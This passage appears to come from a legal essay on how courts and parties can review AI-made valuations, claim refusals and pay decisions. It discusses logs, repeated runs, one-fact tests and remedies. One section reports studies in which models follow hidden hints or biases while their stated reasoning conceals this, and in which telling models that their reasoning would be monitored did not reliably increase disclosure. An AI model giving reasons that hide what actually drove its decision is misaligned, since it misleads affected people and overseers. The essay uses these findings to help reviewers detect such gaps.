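Six months is also too short for contract litigation. The Munich expert delivered his report on 11 October 2016, and the landlord's main evidence, a report by its own valuer, followed on 24 April 2017. If a model had set the rent instead and its operator had kept the logs for exactly six months, the operator could have deleted them 13 days before the valuer reported. Germany's ordinary limitation period of three years is a more sensible minimum, and the parties should keep the logs longer once a dispute begins.

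### What to keep on record

Part of the record must be made at the time of the decision. LG München I could follow its own expert's report only after he had written several supplements and answered questions at a hearing. A human expert can remember why he chose a figure, but a language model asked for its reasons a year later writes a new text, which may have little to do with the original calculation.

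The parties can require the following record in their contract. It should go to both of them, or to a neutral custodian if it contains trade secrets.

| Item | What to keep | Which review standard uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | The clause, the agreed method and any valid changes | All of them; in English expert determination, a material departure is enough to defeat the result |
| Inputs | The data the system received, with their source and date | Reasonable determination and rationality review, to find irrelevant or missing factors; manifest incorrectness and manifest error, to find false facts |
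| Instructions | The prompt and whatever the system was set to optimise | Reasonable determination and rationality review, to find an improper purpose; free discretion, to find bad faith; English mandate review |
| Model version and settings | The exact version, any settings that affect the output and any random seed (the starting number for its random choices) | English mandate review; under the other standards, a re-run that tests the decision |
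| Output | The complete result of every run, including rejected ones | Reasonable determination and manifest inequity, to measure the error; free discretion, to find selective use of runs |
| Stated reasons | The explanation issued with the decision, including calculations and comparable cases | The German uncheckable-reasons test; manifest error; the process limb of rationality review |
| Human changes | Who checked or changed the output, when and why | Mandate review, to establish who decided; rationality review, to see what that person considered |
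| Comparable decisions | The system's results in similar cases | Reasonable determination and rationality review, to find unequal treatment; manifest inequity, to find a tilt that undermines neutrality |

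## Testing an AI decision after the event

With a complete record, a reviewer can put the same facts to the same decision-maker again. A language model can start afresh without access to its first answer, whereas a human reconsidering a case would remember it. The reviewer can also change one fact at a time, compare the result with similar cases and outside evidence, and check whether the stated reasons match the facts that changed the result.

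Suppose a household insurer uses a language model to decide water damage claims. The policy covers burst pipes but not gradual leaks. A plumber's report describes a corroded pipe that gave way overnight. The system refuses the claim because it classes the damage as gradual, and the policyholder objects.

### Running the same decision again

The simplest test is to repeat the decision several times with the same inputs, instructions, model version and settings. If every run ends in a refusal, chance probably did not decide the claim. If some runs end in payment, the policyholder's facts do not explain why she was refused, because they were the same in every run.

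The answers can differ because a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and usually picks each one at random, according to the probabilities it calculates for every possible next token. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the model always takes the most probable token.

Even then the output can change. Computers round their intermediate results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can produce a slightly different total. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that providers process several customers' requests in a batch, whose size can change how the computer does the sums. The policyholder's result may therefore depend on how busy the service was when the insurer submitted her claim.

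Such small differences matter mainly in close cases. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared several models and types of chip and found that the variation was negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8. Legal disputes can be close in this sense. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) took 500 questions from real cases and asked leading models of the time which side should win. Even at temperature zero, the same model sometimes named a different winner when asked the identical question again.

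A later re-run may also test the wrong system. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) warns that providers can replace a model without changing its name. It also describes software that makes repeated outputs identical. An insurer that uses such software with its own frozen copy of the model can prevent both unnoticed replacement and varying outputs, but the system will also repeat any mistakes.

### A claim refused in 31 of 50 runs

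Suppose the reviewer runs the water damage claim 50 times and gets 31 refusals, or 62 per cent. This is only an estimate of how often the system would refuse the claim over many more runs. The usual formula for a 95 per cent interval is

*p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

where *p* is the share of refusals and *n* the number of runs. It gives roughly 49 to 75 per cent, so the system may be evenly split. If 1,000 runs produced the same share, the interval would shrink to about 59 to 65 per cent, but the reviewer would still not know whether the pipe burst or leaked. Nor are 50 runs 50 independent opinions. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, an experiment with AI judges, compare repeated runs to asking the same individual again.

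Under English rationality review, the insurer would be relying on its own opinion of the claim, as BP did in *Braganza*. The refusal would probably pass the outcome limb if a reasonable insurer could read the plumber's report either way. The policyholder has a better argument about the process, because the insurer ran the system once and left the choice between two answers to chance, which is close to using the dart board in *Hills*.

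A split between runs does not prove that the evidence was balanced, since a badly worded instruction could also cause one. This weakens the insurer's possible reply that chance mattered only because the evidence was balanced and somebody had to decide. A rational insurer that knew its system would pay this claim in 19 runs out of 50 would surely ask someone to read the report. An insurer that did not know this because it had never tested the system should not benefit from its ignorance.

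If both sides had agreed to accept a neutral system's finding, the policyholder would have to show that the finding was manifestly incorrect. The 62 per cent would hardly help her, because it measures how consistently the system answers, while the legal test is whether an expert who had studied the material would condemn the finding without hesitation. If anything, the 19 contrary answers suggest that the question is arguable, which favours upholding the refusal. The same would be true under the manifest inequity test if the system had set a term instead of finding a fact.

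She should read the 19 answers instead of counting them. If they all mention the plumber's remark that the pipe gave way overnight, and none of the 31 refusals do, she has found a specific error to show to an expert.

The insurer could make its system more consistent by running each claim 51 times and following the majority. If the true refusal rate is 62 per cent, the majority would refuse this claim about 96 per cent of the time. If the pipe did burst, this would raise the system's error rate on the claim from 62 per cent to about 96 per cent.

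### Consistent mistakes

Newer models are more consistent than those of 2025, but they still make both random and consistent mistakes. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured how much models' scores fall when they must be right every time. The Google researchers wrote 544 questions in 136 groups of four. Each group had an original question and three close variants, such as one with different names or reordered clauses. At least three out of four people had solved each original. Eighteen models answered every question six times without tools such as web search.

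The table shows five of the models. The last column gives the chance that a model answers all four questions in a group correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in total.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

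The top five models scored 96 to 98 per cent on a single try but averaged 85.8 per cent on the stricter measure. Much of this drop occurs because small error rates compound over repeated answers. If a model is right 99 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it gets 16 answers in a row right only 85 per cent of the time.

On average, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong in all six runs, and the rest from questions that it sometimes got right. Repeating the decision unchanged would reveal only the second kind of mistake. The model could refuse the policyholder's claim 50 times out of 50 because it misreads the same date every time.

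A reviewer can expose some of these consistent mistakes by reordering the documents in the file, or rewording a sentence without changing its meaning, and running the model again. When one of the 12 best models failed on a group of four questions, it usually failed on just one and got the other three right every time. If the refusal becomes a payment when the plumber's report comes before the photographs, the original decision depended on the order of the documents, which the insurer could hardly defend.

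These scores are not error rates for insurance claims, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed during the design stage. But nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images, so more caution seems warranted when a system assesses damage from photographs than when it works from text.

### Changing one fact

To find out what influenced a decision, a reviewer can change one fact, keep everything else the same and run the system again. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the model Gemma 3 27B misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 runs. The code used the names "max" and "min" for two numbers that were not a maximum and a minimum. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 runs. A full investigation with 5 to 15 such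 experiments cost about one or two dollars, so cost is a poor reason not to test a disputed claim.

Suppose the insurer's file also contains the policyholder's postcode and a call-centre note that she "sounded angry". The reviewer tests both.

| Version of the file | Refusals in 50 runs | Change in refusal rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 31 | – |
| Different postcode | 27 | −8 points (−27 to +11) |
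| Note about anger removed | 8 | −46 points (−63 to −29) |

The note clearly influenced the system, though it has nothing to do with the pipe. Under rationality review, this is much stronger evidence than the 62 per cent, because it shows that an irrelevant matter probably changed the result. The postcode test is inconclusive, because the difference could be due to chance or to a real effect that 50 runs are too few to detect.

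The test is easier for a pricing model that always returns the same price for the same data. The heating customer's case needs only one extra run with a higher switching score. If her tariff falls from €109 to €106, her original score had raised it.

Small influences are much harder to find in a single case. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on hiring, loan and university admission decisions, using pairs of applications that differed in one respect. Many factors that the models did not give as reasons shifted approval rates by about 2 to 6 percentage points. For example, across 2,500 loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants 3.7 points more often when the file listed a minority religion instead of a majority one.

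A reviewer would need about 2,700 runs of each version to reliably detect a 3.7-point effect on the policyholder's refusal rate. Looking for such effects across many customers' files is more practical, but only the insurer has those files. An effect that is small on average may still be large in a few close cases, so a reviewer should test the disputed file as well.

The test has other limits. A changed name may suggest a different social class as well as a different ethnic background, so the reviewer cannot be sure which mattered. Arcuschin and colleagues discarded 42 per cent of their candidate factors after checking for such problems. A reviewer can test only factors that somebody has thought of. The result also does not show whether the system was allowed to use a factor. If the policy excludes old pipes, for example, the pipe's age should influence the decision.

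The reviewer should also change facts that *ought* to matter. An employer whose contract requires it to consider client feedback can replace good feedback with bad and see whether the proposed bonus falls. If the bonus never falls, even when the feedback is terrible, the system has probably ignored that criterion.

### When equally accurate models disagree

A reviewer can also look at how the insurer decided similar claims. If it paid nine out of ten earlier claims for corroded pipes that gave way overnight, it should be able to explain why it refused the tenth. This comparison is less precise than a one-factor test, because real claims differ in many ways, but it shows how the insurer treated its customers. It cannot reveal a mistake that the system makes in every case, which the reviewer can find only with outside evidence, such as a second plumber's opinion or, in a valuation, actual sale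 prices.

Another AI model may be unreliable as the outside check, because two models can be equally accurate overall and still reach opposite decisions about the same person. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) gives the example of a model that refuses a loan which an equally accurate model would approve. This happens because the same training data can support many different models, and models with the same overall accuracy can get different cases wrong.

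Two models that each decide 90 per cent of claims correctly may disagree on none of the claims, if they make the same mistakes, or on as many as 20 per cent, if their mistakes never overlap. If their mistakes are independent, they disagree on 18 per cent.

Studies differ on how serious disagreement between equally valid models is. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) examined 1,500 medical models and found that equally valid ones could contradict each other about the same patient. Combining several models and letting them abstain reduced the conflicts and improved accuracy. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), on predicting reoffending, is more reassuring. It points out that many different models may make largely the same predictions, so disagreement can be far less severe than worst-case calculations suggest.

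A reviewer therefore needs to measure disagreement in the disputed case. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) describes several ways to do so. One is to calculate the share of comparable models that contradict the model used, and another is to repeat this calculation on slightly altered versions of the case.

If the policyholder finds one model that is as accurate as the insurer's and would approve her claim, she has shown only that the claim is arguable. Similarly, a second valuer's different figure does not make the first manifestly wrong. Her case is stronger if 19 out of 20 such models would approve the claim, because the insurer then has to explain why its model is the exception.

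Even broad agreement between models is not conclusive, because models can make the same mistake. In one of Kelly and colleagues' groups of questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, although they rarely failed the other three.

Predictive multiplicity also makes it easier for a party to manipulate the choice of model. A buyer can try ten valuation models and propose the one that gives the lowest price, and that model may be as accurate on average as the other nine.

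### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

In the water damage example, the refusal letter cites gradual corrosion but not the policyholder's anger. Removing the note about her anger cut the refusals from 31 to 8, so the letter omits something that influenced the decision, even if its account of the corrosion is true.

Arcuschin and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 two loan applications with identical finances that differed only in a sentence about religion. The model rejected one, citing the applicant's debts, and approved the other on the ground that good credit outweighed the same debts. Its reasoning did not mention religion. Among all the pairs where changing the religion changed the decision, the model cited religion as a reason in only 12.4 per cent.

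Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the deployer may keep this text even if the customer never sees it. Researchers often test the reasoning by planting a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model follows the hint, they check whether the reasoning shows this. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) searched the output of models with public weights for keywords acknowledging the hint. These appeared in the reasoning text about 87.5 per cent of the time, but in the visible answer only about 28.6 per cent of the time.

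*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) looked more closely at this gap, using 498 questions, six kinds of hint and 12 models. Models followed the misleading hint in 10,506 cases. The reasoning and the visible answer diverged in 55.4 per cent of these cases, and the rate for individual models ranged from 19.6 to 94.7 per cent. The policyholder should therefore ask for the stored reasoning as well as the refusal letter.

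The stored reasoning can be incomplete too. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models questions on which people disagree, along with clues about the user's views. The clues came either from the user's message or from a tool the model appeared to have used, such as an email search. They either stated the user's view openly or left the model to infer it.

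When their answers matched the user's view, all 15 models were less likely to state in their reasoning that they had tailored the answers if the clue to that view came from a tool. The gap ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. All 15 were also less likely to state this if they had to infer the user's view. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably increase disclosure. This is a serious weakness in claims handling, where a system gets much of its information from documents and often has to infer what they mean.

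However, *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research showing that written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to complete the task. A twelve-step calculation of a repair bill is therefore more trustworthy than a paragraph justifying a simple refusal. Planted hints are also artificial, and a model may treat ordinary evidence differently.

Examining a model's internal activity does not yet solve the problem. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI system three tools that read a model's internal activity, then asked it to predict whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. None of the tools improved its predictions. Developers' documents are not enough either, because no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of tests of whether its models' reasoning is faithful, according to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*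 (2026).

How much it matters whether a model's explanation matches how it reached its decision depends on what the reviewer wants to know. A list of comparable sales lets a specialist check a share price even if the model reached the price in some other way. That may be enough to satisfy the German rule on uncheckable reasons. But if the complaint is that an irrelevant factor decided the case, the model's explanation is weak evidence, and a one-factor test is much better.

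### Rules and discretion: comparing models with judges

People's written reasons can be incomplete too. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. They varied whether the precedent supported conviction or acquittal, and whether the defendant was sympathetic or unsympathetic. GPT-4o decided each of the four versions 25 times.

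When the precedent supported convicting a sympathetic defendant, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, but only about 40 per cent of the judges did. Sympathy was legally irrelevant, but it influenced the judges, and none of them mentioned it in their reasons. GPT-4o generally followed precedent and ignored sympathy, as law students had done in another version of the experiment. Some newer models responded to sympathy, so a reviewer cannot assume that every model ignores it.

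In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran used a dispute about a car accident. The decision-maker had to choose between Kansas law, which capped the injured passenger's damages, and Nebraska law, which did not. In half the versions, a fixed rule required the law of the place where the accident happened. In the other half, a flexible standard called for the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the designers took to be the state where both people lived.

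GPT-5 chose the answer that the designers considered correct in all 200 runs, while the 61 federal judges did so only 52 per cent of the time. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100 per cent. GPT-4.1 was just as consistent but scored 50 per cent, because it always gave the expected answer under the standard and never under the rule.

The comparison overstates GPT-5's advantage over the judges. Posner and Saran doubt that the flexible standard had only one correct answer, because the legal materials allowed judges to depart from the law of the state where the driver and passenger both lived. Judges also chose the damages cap less often than the expected answers required, perhaps because they thought it unjust to a badly injured person. Some of their "errors" may therefore have been a legitimate use of discretion. The judges also had only 50 minutes and no clerks.

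A model that turns a flexible standard into a fixed rule will treat similar cases alike but may overlook what makes a case unusual, which matters for reasonable determination. A reviewer cannot tell from GPT-5's perfect score whether it weighed the circumstances or applied the usual answer. The reviewer could find out by adding facts that should strongly favour the opposite decision and checking whether the decision changes.

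### How well people review AI decisions

People have to interpret these tests, and many deployers rely on human reviewers instead of testing. People may trust an automated answer too much, which psychologists call automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they had a favourable view of AI.

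*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate. Showing the clinicians visual explanations of the AI's output did not remove the effect. An insurer therefore cannot assume that its staff will catch errors just because the system provides explanations.

Working conditions seem to strongly affect how much people rely on AI advice. In an experiment with medical images, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that time pressure increased reliance, while participants with more professional experience relied on the advice less. However, an expert who distrusts AI may also reject good advice, so experience alone does not ensure that people use the advice well.

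The evidence for automation bias is weaker among experts doing their normal work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers with no expertise or stake in the task. Three tested experts on realistic tasks and found much weaker effects. All four studies that found no bias also used experts on tasks that suited them.

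An experienced claims handler with half an hour to read the plumber's report may therefore be a good check on the system, but a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a refusal, as the customers alleged in *Kisting-Leung v Cigna*, is not. The insurer could reduce the influence of the system's answer by asking the handler to record a provisional decision before seeing it. It could also slip known errors into the handler's files and count how many the handler catches.

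### What successful appeals reveal

Appeals can also reveal mistakes, but they can give a misleading picture of how often mistakes happen. Medicare Advantage plans, private plans within the US public health insurance scheme for older and disabled people, often require approval before treatment. KFF, a health policy research organisation, reported in *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) that in 2025 the largest insurers refused 12 per cent of standard requests and reversed 67 per cent of the refusals that patients or doctors appealed. Reversal rates ranged from 40 per cent at Kaiser Permanente to more than 90 per cent at Centene. The figures do not separate decisions made with AI from other decisions.

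The rate can be even higher for one kind of treatment. The American Medical Association's *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage* cites a figure from the US health department's inspector general that insurers reversed 95 per cent of appealed refusals to admit patients to skilled nursing facilities.

The figures of 67 and 95 per cent cover only refusals that were appealed, so they do not show how often insurers made mistakes across all refusals. People are more likely to appeal if they have a strong case, a helpful doctor or a great deal to lose. An insurer may also reverse a correct refusal because the doctor has since sent a missing document. In Medicare Advantage, an independent body automatically reviews refusals that the insurer upholds, which may encourage insurers to look more carefully at appeals.

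In 2024, insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests, according to *MA insurers made 53 million prior authorization determinations in 2024*, the American Hospital Association's summary of KFF data. Patients or doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of these refusals, and 80.7 per cent of the appeals succeeded. These appeals reversed about 380,000 refusals, or 9 per cent of the total. Nobody appealed the other 88.5 per cent of refusals, so how many of those were wrong remains unknown.

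If every reversal corrected a mistake and every unappealed refusal was right, 9 per cent of all refusals were wrong. If one in ten unappealed refusals was also wrong, the figure is 18 per cent. If unappealed refusals were wrong as often as appealed ones, the figure is 81 per cent. It is impossible to tell from the appeal figures alone which of these is correct.

An insurer that wants to know its real error rate should have experts review a random sample of its decisions, including refusals that nobody appealed. If they examine 400 refusals and find that 20 were wrong, the estimated error rate for refusals is 5 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 3 to 7 per cent. The sample should also include payments, because a customer who receives too much money has no reason to appeal.

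## What happens when a decision is set aside

Suppose the policyholder proves that her water damage claim was refused because of the note about her anger, and a court disregards the refusal. Somebody still has to decide whether the pipe burst or leaked. A legal system can give that task to the court or to another decision-maker, or it can let the agreement fail. It can also let the decision stand and make the decision-maker pay for the loss. The table is based on Kleinschmidt's comparison of European laws as of 2012, with the German rule on valuers added.

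| Consequence | When it applies |
|---|---|
| The court decides | In Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, if a third party's decision is missing or does not bind; in England, mainly if it is missing |
| The same or a new decision-maker tries again | In England and France, if the decision does not bind and the parties can arrange a second attempt |
| The contract fails | In France, if the decision is missing; in Germany and Italy, if the third party had free discretion and made no decision |
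| The decision-maker pays damages | In England, for negligent mistakes, even if the decision binds; in Germany, if a valuation is manifestly incorrect |

### The court takes the expert's place

German judges must make the determination themselves and cannot just appoint another expert and adopt his figure, according to the BGH's *Bestimmung der Leistung durch das Gericht bei Wegfall eines Schiedsgutachters* (VII ZR 53/23, 18 December 2025).

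A developer had converted a building into flats, and the buyers complained of numerous defects. In a court settlement in February 2012, the developer promised to repair them by the end of October. A named expert would then put a price on any remaining defects, and the developer would pay the owners that amount. Both sides agreed to accept his findings.

The expert and one of his employees signed a report in May 2013 that put the cost at roughly €88,000 plus VAT. In October, after an inspection inside the structure, they raised this to between €170,000 and €200,000. The owners sued. In 2021 the BGH confirmed that the named expert had to make the essential findings himself. He was no longer available and the parties could not agree on a successor, so the appeal court in Munich appointed the employee, who arrived at €206,594.27. The court saw no sign that this figure was unfair and ordered the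 developer to pay it.

The BGH overturned the order. If the agreed expert process cannot be carried out, the court takes the expert's place. It may seek expert help, but the new expert only supplies material for the court's decision. The judges must test his report, deal with the objections to it and make any judgement calls themselves. The Munich court had instead reviewed the employee's figure as leniently as if the parties had chosen him. The developer also did not have to accept him as the successor. At most, the settlement required both sides to try to agree on one. The BGH sent the case back to a different panel in Munich, almost 14 years after the settlement.

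A withdrawn AI model is like an expert who has died. If the share sale agreement names version 3 of the valuation model and the vendor has shut it down, version 4 is in much the same position as the expert's employee. It comes from the same vendor, but the parties never agreed to be bound by its judgement. A German court could consider version 4's price as evidence, but could not adopt it just because it looked plausible. If the price comes without reasons, the judges will have little to test and will need a human valuer.

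The parties could avoid this by appointing the vendor, with whatever model it currently uses. The Munich court reasoned similarly that the parties had really chosen the expert's office, but the BGH rejected that reading of the settlement.

Having the court decide instead also changes how much error the parties must accept. If version 3 had priced shares worth €5 million at €4.5 million, the seller would very probably have been bound by that price. If version 3 is shut down before it sets a price, the court must aim for the right figure, without the tolerance of 20 or 25 per cent. The seller may therefore gain €500,000 from the shutdown, less the cost of a lawsuit. Parties who want to keep the quick, approximate method can name a successor model in the contract.

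### Sending the decision back

According to Kleinschmidt, when an expert's decision does not bind under English law, the agreed process remains intact and the parties have to complete it. Some judges have let the same expert try again, while others have wanted a new one. Since *Sudbrook v Eggleton* (1983), English courts have been able to supply a missing decision, but they have not extended this power to decisions that do not bind.

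Recent cases are less strict than this suggests. In *Nawaz-Khan v UAP*, the judge took the two wrong sums off the price, which required no new valuation. In *Shafi v Rutherford*, the dental practice did need a new valuation, and the Court of Appeal sent the matter to a different expert. The Quebec judge in *ARIHQ* likewise left the parties to choose a new arbitrator.

Kleinschmidt prefers that the court decide, because a second expert takes time and money and the parties may litigate that expert's decision too. He concedes that a new expert may be faster than a court and that the parties may accept the expert's decision more readily. A second attempt by an AI system takes almost no time or money, which weakens his first objection, but his objection about further litigation becomes stronger because an unchanged model may repeat the mistake.

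A human expert can read the judgment and see where he went wrong, but the lawsuit does not change how a model processes the same file. In the water damage example, running the model again would produce another refusal with a probability of about 62 per cent, or about 16 per cent if someone first removed the note about the policyholder's anger.

A court or internal reviewer should therefore specify what has to change first.

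| Why the decision fell | What should happen before a second attempt |
|---|---|
| Someone uploaded the wrong accounts | Upload the right ones; the same model can decide |
| An irrelevant note influenced the result | Remove the note and check the file for similar remarks |
| The vendor added "value cautiously" to the agreed prompt | Restore the agreed prompt |
| The model consistently misreads a term or uses the wrong method | Correct the model and test it, or use another decision-maker |
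| The model systematically favours one side | Use another decision-maker |

The parties should also fix the number of new runs in advance and keep all the outputs. Otherwise, the side that liked the old price could keep rerunning the model until it produced that price again. For the same reason, they should choose any replacement model before seeing what price it produces.

### When the contract fails

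Letting the contract fail is the oldest solution, and Kleinschmidt reports that English and Italian law once followed it. Its effect depends on the third party's task. If he had to complete a new contract, there is no contract. If he had to adjust an existing one, it continues unchanged, so a heating contract priced at €100 a month would stay at that price. If he had to find a fact, the court finds it instead.

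The drafters of the German Code thought that a contract should logically fail when the third party's decision does not bind. They let the court replace the decision instead, because unwinding a contract is difficult and the parties presumably want to keep it. A buyer may have run the engineering company for a year, hired staff and replaced machines before a court disregards the price. Returning the shares would then create a larger dispute than the one about their value.

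Kleinschmidt adds that replacement stops a party who regrets the deal from escaping it by sabotaging the process. Sabotage is easy if only one side controls access to a model. A buyer who expects a high price could cancel the software licence or withhold the order book, and would escape the deal if the contract then failed. This is another reason to be careful with free discretion, where a missing decision still ends the contract in Germany.

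### Suing the valuer

Kleinschmidt traces the English preference for damages to the courts' inability, or unwillingness, to replace a third party's decision. A judge who disregarded a valuation could not supply a better one, so the parties would have been left with an unfinished contract. The courts instead made the valuer liable to the disadvantaged party for negligence, which had a similar financial effect. Saidov's history suggests that the availability of damages also made courts less willing to intervene, since English courts stopped correcting valuers' mistakes only after they had accepted that valuers could be liable.

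Kleinschmidt objects to the cost and risk of suing the valuer, and also argues that damages can give the losing party unjustified protection if the other party is bankrupt, because the valuer may still be able to pay. In an international sale, the valuer's liability may also fall under a different national law from the contract, with rules that do not fit the contract.

His best point is that anyone who accepts liability for negligence has conceded the case for review, because parties truly content to bear every mistake would not need compensation for any. Damages also let the party who benefits from a mistake keep an undeserved gain. If a buyer pays €3.5 million for shares worth €5 million, he keeps the €1.5 million difference, and the valuer or his insurer compensates the seller.

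German law offers both remedies. In *Offenbar unrichtiges Schiedsgutachten*, the case about car values from a data line, the BGH held that a valuer can owe damages for a manifestly incorrect report and does not have a judge's protection from liability. He owes proper work to everyone who agreed to accept his valuation, even if only one of them hired him. If the facts it alleged were true, the dealer could therefore sue the valuation organisation directly, although only the leasing company had hired it.

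The dealer could also reclaim any overpayment from the leasing company. It could choose whom to sue, as long as it did not recover the same loss twice. The BGH compared the dealer to someone who buys a horse after a vet has examined it carelessly. The buyer can claim against the vet without first pursuing the seller.

If the vendor of the valuation model knowingly acted as a neutral valuer for both sides, the seller who lost €1.5 million would have the same choice. She could sue the vendor even if only the buyer had signed its terms. This would matter if the buyer had since gone bankrupt. It is less clear whether a liability exclusion in those terms would bind her, because the BGH did not have to decide that.

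A valuer fails in his task only if the report is manifestly incorrect, so a vendor would normally not be liable for a model whose valuation is 10 per cent too low. The BGH did not decide whether the organisation had to check or correct the price-guide figures it passed on. AI vendors often build on other companies' data and models, so a contract with a vendor should state who verifies them.

### One defect in thousands of decisions

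The car dealer, whose two sister companies had assigned their claims to it, had enough money at stake to justify a lawsuit. Most people affected by a defective AI system have much less at stake.

Correcting decisions case by case works well for one bad valuation but hardly affects a system that makes the same mistake in every bill. Suppose the heating supplier's system overcharges 20,000 customers by €9 a month. The supplier collects an extra €2.16 million a year, but each customer loses only €108. If 200 of them sue and recover everything, the supplier repays €21,600, or 1 per cent, and a judgment that corrects their tariffs doesn't change anyone else's.

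A good record makes a broader remedy practical. If the supplier has kept the inputs and settings, it can correct the defect, recalculate all 20,000 bills and refund the difference, which might take human clerks months. A contract or regulator could require such a recalculation whenever a reviewer finds a defect that may have affected other decisions. The recalculation will probably also show that some customers were undercharged, so the rule should settle whether they must pay more. The supplier should bear that loss, since it chose the system and the customers could not have noticed the mistake.

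### Review and correction in platform work

The European Union's Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) goes further than ordinary contract law by requiring companies to prevent a wrong decision from happening again. It covers people who find work through digital platforms, such as delivery riders and drivers, and most of its rules on automated decisions apply to the self-employed as well as employees.

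A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account. For other decisions that a system makes or supports, including those about pay and job allocation, the worker can ask for an explanation and a review. The platform must provide a contact person with the competence, training and authority to discuss the decision. It must answer a request for review in writing, with adequate reasons, within two weeks.

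If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, offer adequate compensation. It must also take the steps necessary to avoid such decisions in future, which may mean changing the system or switching it off. The same duties apply if the platform discovers the infringement through its own monitoring, without a complaint.

The platform must correct a wrongful decision within two weeks "of the adoption of the decision". On a literal reading, this deadline can pass before the platform's answer to a review request is due. If the platform refuses to pay a rider on 1 March and she requests a review on 4 March, its answer is due by 18 March, but the correction is due by 15 March. National laws could solve this by counting the two weeks for correction from the platform's decision on her request.

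The directive also excludes some workers from the rights to an explanation and review, namely those who also count as "business users" under an earlier EU regulation on online platforms, broadly traders who use a platform to sell to consumers. The rule that a human must decide on suspensions has no such exception, but a manager who approved hundreds of suspensions without opening the files would be open to the same objection as Cigna's doctors. The directive requires correction only when a decision infringes the worker's rights, and it does not define how unfair a pay decision must be to infringe them. That still depends largely on the contract and national law.

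Enforcement is stronger than in an ordinary contract dispute. Worker representatives can bring proceedings for several people at once, and courts can order platforms to disclose evidence, including confidential information. Breaches of the rules on automated decisions can lead to fines up to the GDPR's higher limit of €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater.

Member states had to put all this into national law by 2 December 2026. *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026) reports that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so on time. About ten others had finished consultations or published work plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had implemented parts of the directive. France was still drafting its law the day before the deadline, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights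 Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) reports that Germany's chamber of parliament for the federal states had recently had to ask the government for a draft bill.

The delay matters because a directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies. Until Germany passes its law, a rider in Berlin whose pay an algorithm has cut cannot use the directive to make the platform review the decision within two weeks or change its system. She has to rely on the GDPR and her contract. If she wins, the platform may owe her the missing pay while its algorithm continues to underpay other riders.

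## Choosing the review standard for AI decisions

If the rider in Berlin sues for her missing pay, the court has to decide how closely to examine a figure that an algorithm produced. In *Rethinking Appellate Review in the Age of AI-Assisted Judicial Decisions*, Schlegel makes a case for letting appeal courts decide everything afresh when a judge has used AI, including points on which they normally defer. But the mere use of software may not change the review at all. In *Espinoza Cotacahi*, an immigration case described by the law firm Torkin Manes, speculation about how an officer had used a program did not make his decision unreasonable, because his reasons showed that he had applied the law to the facts.

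The standard of review should vary between AI decisions. The valuation model in the share sale and the rider's pay system might run on the same language model, but the seller helped choose the valuation model, while the rider had no say in the pay system. Courts have long varied the standard for human decision-makers for similar reasons. Most of those reasons also apply to AI, though several need adjusting.

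### Why courts defer, and whether the reasons still hold

Courts review a neutral valuer's decision less strictly than a party's because both sides chose the valuer and neither controls him. An accountant appointed as valuer normally stays independent, but an AI model may not, because whoever writes its instructions, selects its data or installs its updates can change its answers without the other side noticing. A court should therefore ask who controlled the system when it made the disputed decision, as well as who chose it.

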